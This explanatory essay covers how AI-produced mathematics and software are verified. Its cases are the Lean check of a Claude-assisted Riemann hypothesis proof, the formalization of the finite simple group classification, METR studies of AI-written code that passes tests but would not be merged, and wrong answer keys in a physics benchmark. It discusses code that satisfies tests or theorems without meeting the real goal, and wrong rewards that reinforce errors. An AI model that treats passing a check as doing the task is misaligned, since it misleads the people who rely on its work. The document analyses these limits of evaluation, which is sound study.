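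In some fields, there is no agreed statement to compare the formal one with. In *Formalization of QFT?*, the mathematician Peter Woit discusses a Lean project that claimed to formalize a quantum field theory. Physicists and mathematicians have no accepted definition of such a theory, so the project took one from a textbook. Woit accepts the theorem, which experts have long understood, but he objects that the chosen definition doesn't apply to the theories that matter in fundamental physics, and that most of the work went into fitting a simple case to that definition.

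### Checking the Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function takes in a complex number and returns another. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that every input for which the function returns zero has a real part of exactly 1/2, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. If it is true, the number of primes below a given number deviates as little as possible from the formula that estimates it.

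Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis on November 20, 2026, which he had found with the company's model Claude. He published a four-page note and 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files. Eight days earlier, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had set out four questions to ask about any claimed Lean verification. The Lean and Mathlib communities used these questions to certify the proof the day after its release. The table summarizes their joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

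| Question | How the communities answered it |
|---|---|
| Is the formal statement right? | It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
| Does it prove that statement? | They put the statement in a separate file that imports only Mathlib, and two programs found that it matched Alpöge's theorem |
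| Does it exploit a flaw in Lean? | Several independently written checkers accepted the exported proof |

Neither Alpöge nor Claude had written the formal statement, which was the best protection against its differing from the intended one. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described Mathlib's version some 20 months earlier, before anyone had a proof it could have been written to fit. The statement takes one line but can still be written incorrectly. It has to exclude 1 explicitly, because the zeta function has no value there, while a function in Lean must return something for every input.

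Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, also tested the meaning of the statement by using the proof to derive other propositions known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) also reports that Sutherland found the proof used only the three standard axioms. Two programs checked the whole proof, nanoda in under 28 minutes and con-leche in a little over three.

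Con-leche and a third checker, con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof if set theory is sound. The communities also ran their checks on an exported copy without executable code, in case the original files held something malicious. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks independently and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Sutherland put the chance that something was wrong at approximately zero.

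### Seventeen million lines, then 76,000

Several programs can therefore check the proof, but no human can follow it yet. Alpöge admits to not yet understanding all of it. Only one of the roughly 175,000 files contained any comments.

Volunteers who tried to shorten the proof found that the final argument takes up 6.6% of the code and that the rest builds tools for it, much of it established mathematics that nobody had yet added to Mathlib. Deleting everything the theorem didn't use would have removed only about 8% of the code, and their reduced version never compiled.

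On November 25, Anthropic's Luke Sernau released a rewrite, again with Claude writing all the code. IT之家's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* (2026) describes how Sernau first expanded the nested definitions into one long, flat proof, which exposed repetition spread across separate files. After simplifying the flat proof, he put it back into nested form, replacing some arguments with completely different ones. Sernau's team ran the result, about 76,000 lines of code, through Lean's own kernel and several independent checkers, which all accepted it.

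At ten seconds a line and eight hours a day, reading the original would take about 24 years of working days, and reading the short version would take a little over five weeks. No one could keep up that pace and still follow the mathematics. Sernau also released a second version for readers, with explanations and a guide. It has about 300,000 lines of code, four times as many as the short version, so the shortest proof is evidently not the easiest to follow. When these versions came out, no mathematician had read the proof in full, and there was no accompanying paper.

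### Errors in a proof that people had accepted

The classification of finite simple groups is nearly the opposite case. These groups are the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, and mathematicians had long accepted a proof of about 15,000 pages that the list of them is complete. In October 2026 Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version, described in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*. Dozens of AI agents, directed by Axiom's staff, wrote it in 24 days. They found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

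Experts had accepted invalid steps, but the theorem they believed was true anyway. This differs somewhat from cases where a language model reaches the right answer by wrong reasoning. A model that guesses a constant from one example has no argument to repair, whereas group theorists understood the structure of their proof well enough that most of its faults could be small. This is some evidence that people who understand a subject find true theorems even when they check proofs carelessly. However, it comes from a single proof that generations of specialists had worked on, and an ordinary paper would surely have received less attention.

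Formalizing a proof also doesn't require fully understanding it. The Fields medalist Peter Scholze asked Lean users to check a theorem about which he had "some small lingering doubts". According to slides by Lean FRO (2026), the nonprofit that develops Lean, Johan Commelin led a team that verified and even simplified the proof without fully understanding it. Scholze compared the proof to a thick jungle and called Lean an assistant in navigating it.

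### Is understanding the point?

On September 11, 2026, two months before the Riemann proof, Terence Tao and 24 other Fields medalists published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but objected that companies treat famous problems as a benchmark, when solving them is only a proxy for the understanding mathematicians want. This is Goodhart's law applied to a whole discipline. For most of history a person could hardly solve a great problem without understanding it, so prizes and careers could reward the solution, but an AI system can now supply a solution without the understanding.

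The Clay Mathematics Institute takes a similar view of its own prizes. In a statement on December 4, 2026, it called the Riemann announcement an event of enormous historical importance, but said that the principles behind the prize concern both correctness and the wide acceptance that comes from understanding. The rules also require a qualifying publication and a wait of at least two years. *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that James Maynard, another Fields medalist, was "super excited" that someone had solved the problem but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI.

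The usual argument for valuing the proof anyway is that many published theorems assume the hypothesis or its generalized form, which Alpöge also proved. The theorems whose assumption the proof covers became unconditional at once, and people can use them without understanding the proof.

This is true, but it matters less than it sounds. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* notes that computers had already confirmed that trillions of zeros lie where Riemann said. Most number theorists also believed the hypothesis, so the proof changed the status of those theorems more than anyone's confidence in them. In International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, expects a much larger benefit, a dictionary between branches of mathematics that were only partly connected. But he was talking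 about a proof that is both correct and understood.

A better argument for the proof is that it makes understanding easier to reach. Mathematicians who study an unchecked argument of this size risk spending years on something false. Here they know that every step holds, and they can ask a model to explain any part and test any simplification in hours. In the announcement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge guessed that the argument would be "massively simplified, likely immediately", and it became much shorter in five days. Tao and colleagues could fairly reply that somebody still has to explain the proof, and that nobody has offered a benchmark for explaining it. The two sides disagree less about this proof than about whether people will take the time to understand it when the next one is already on its way.

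### Tests that pass and code that nobody wants

For most code, the only check is a test suite, which covers only the cases it contains. A function that treats every fourth year as a leap year passes tests for 2023, 2024 and 2028 but gives the wrong answer for 2100.

In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), the evaluation organization METR measured how much such tests miss. It gave 18 real tasks from large open-source projects to an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent's code passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of the tasks, but none of it was fit to merge as it stood. The agent typically hadn't written adequate tests or documentation, or its code fell short on formatting and quality.

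METR's larger study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), used SWE-bench Verified, a standard benchmark of software repairs. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes and would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests. That figure is adjusted for how often maintainers reject human work, since under the same conditions they approved only 68% of human-written changes that the projects had already merged.

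Some objections concerned style, while others were that the change didn't fix the problem or broke something else. METR doesn't call this a limit on what the agents could do, since they had no chance to revise after a reviewer's comments, as a human programmer would have. The agents date from mid-2024 to late 2025, and today's are much better, so the share may well have fallen. But the reason for the gap remains, because a test suite doesn't measure whether the next programmer can work with the code.

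A formal proof can cover infinitely many cases. Between February and April 2026, Kim Morrison of Lean FRO and the coding agent Claude Code built a compression library in Lean and proved that compressing and then decompressing any input under one gibibyte returns exactly the original data. *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (chihchengliang, 2026) says that no test suite could establish this.

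But a program that returned its input unchanged in both directions would also satisfy this theorem. The theorem doesn't cover whether the files get smaller or whether other software can open them. Tests are good at catching faults like these, and Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, says the library passed its test suite before anyone proved it correct.

The theorem also covers only part of the software. In *log who watches the watchers*, kirancodes had Claude test the library with damaged and malicious inputs for about 19 hours. More than 105 million runs turned up four inputs that caused crashes and one serious memory error. That error was in Lean's runtime, the software that executes Lean programs. Another weakness was in an archive reader that nobody had verified. None of this contradicts the theorem, but a user's server could still crash.

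Somebody therefore has to decide what is worth proving. In Tau Ceti, one of Lean FRO's projects, mathematicians choose the targets and AI agents write the proofs. Other AI systems then review each contribution against published rubrics, according to Lean FRO's current roadmap. The kernel still guarantees the logic, but judging whether a definition is sensible now falls partly to language models, which have weaknesses as judges.

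### When the answer key is wrong

An answer key is also a checker, and it can contain human errors. Chandra and colleagues (2026) found such errors in *TheoPhysEval*, a set of 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics. Several answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were at first marked wrong because they didn't match the reference solutions. Closer inspection showed that the model was right and the human solutions were wrong. GPT-6 Astra's final score was 49 out of 50.

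Errors in the answer key matter more as models improve. Suppose a test has 1,000 problems and 20 of the reference answers are wrong. If a model is equally accurate on every problem and never makes the same mistake as the key, then at 70% accuracy about 314 of its answers won't match the key, and about 14 of those will be correct. At 99% accuracy, about 30 won't match, and about 20 of those will be correct. A mismatch therefore nearly always means that the weaker model is wrong, but with the stronger model, the key is about twice as likely to be wrong as the model is.

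A wrong entry in an answer key does more harm in training than in testing. An outcome reward based on it penalizes every correct solution to the problem and rewards only responses that repeat the error. Reviewing cases where the model and the key disagree, as Chandra and colleagues did, finds many of the wrong entries but misses those where both give the same wrong answer.
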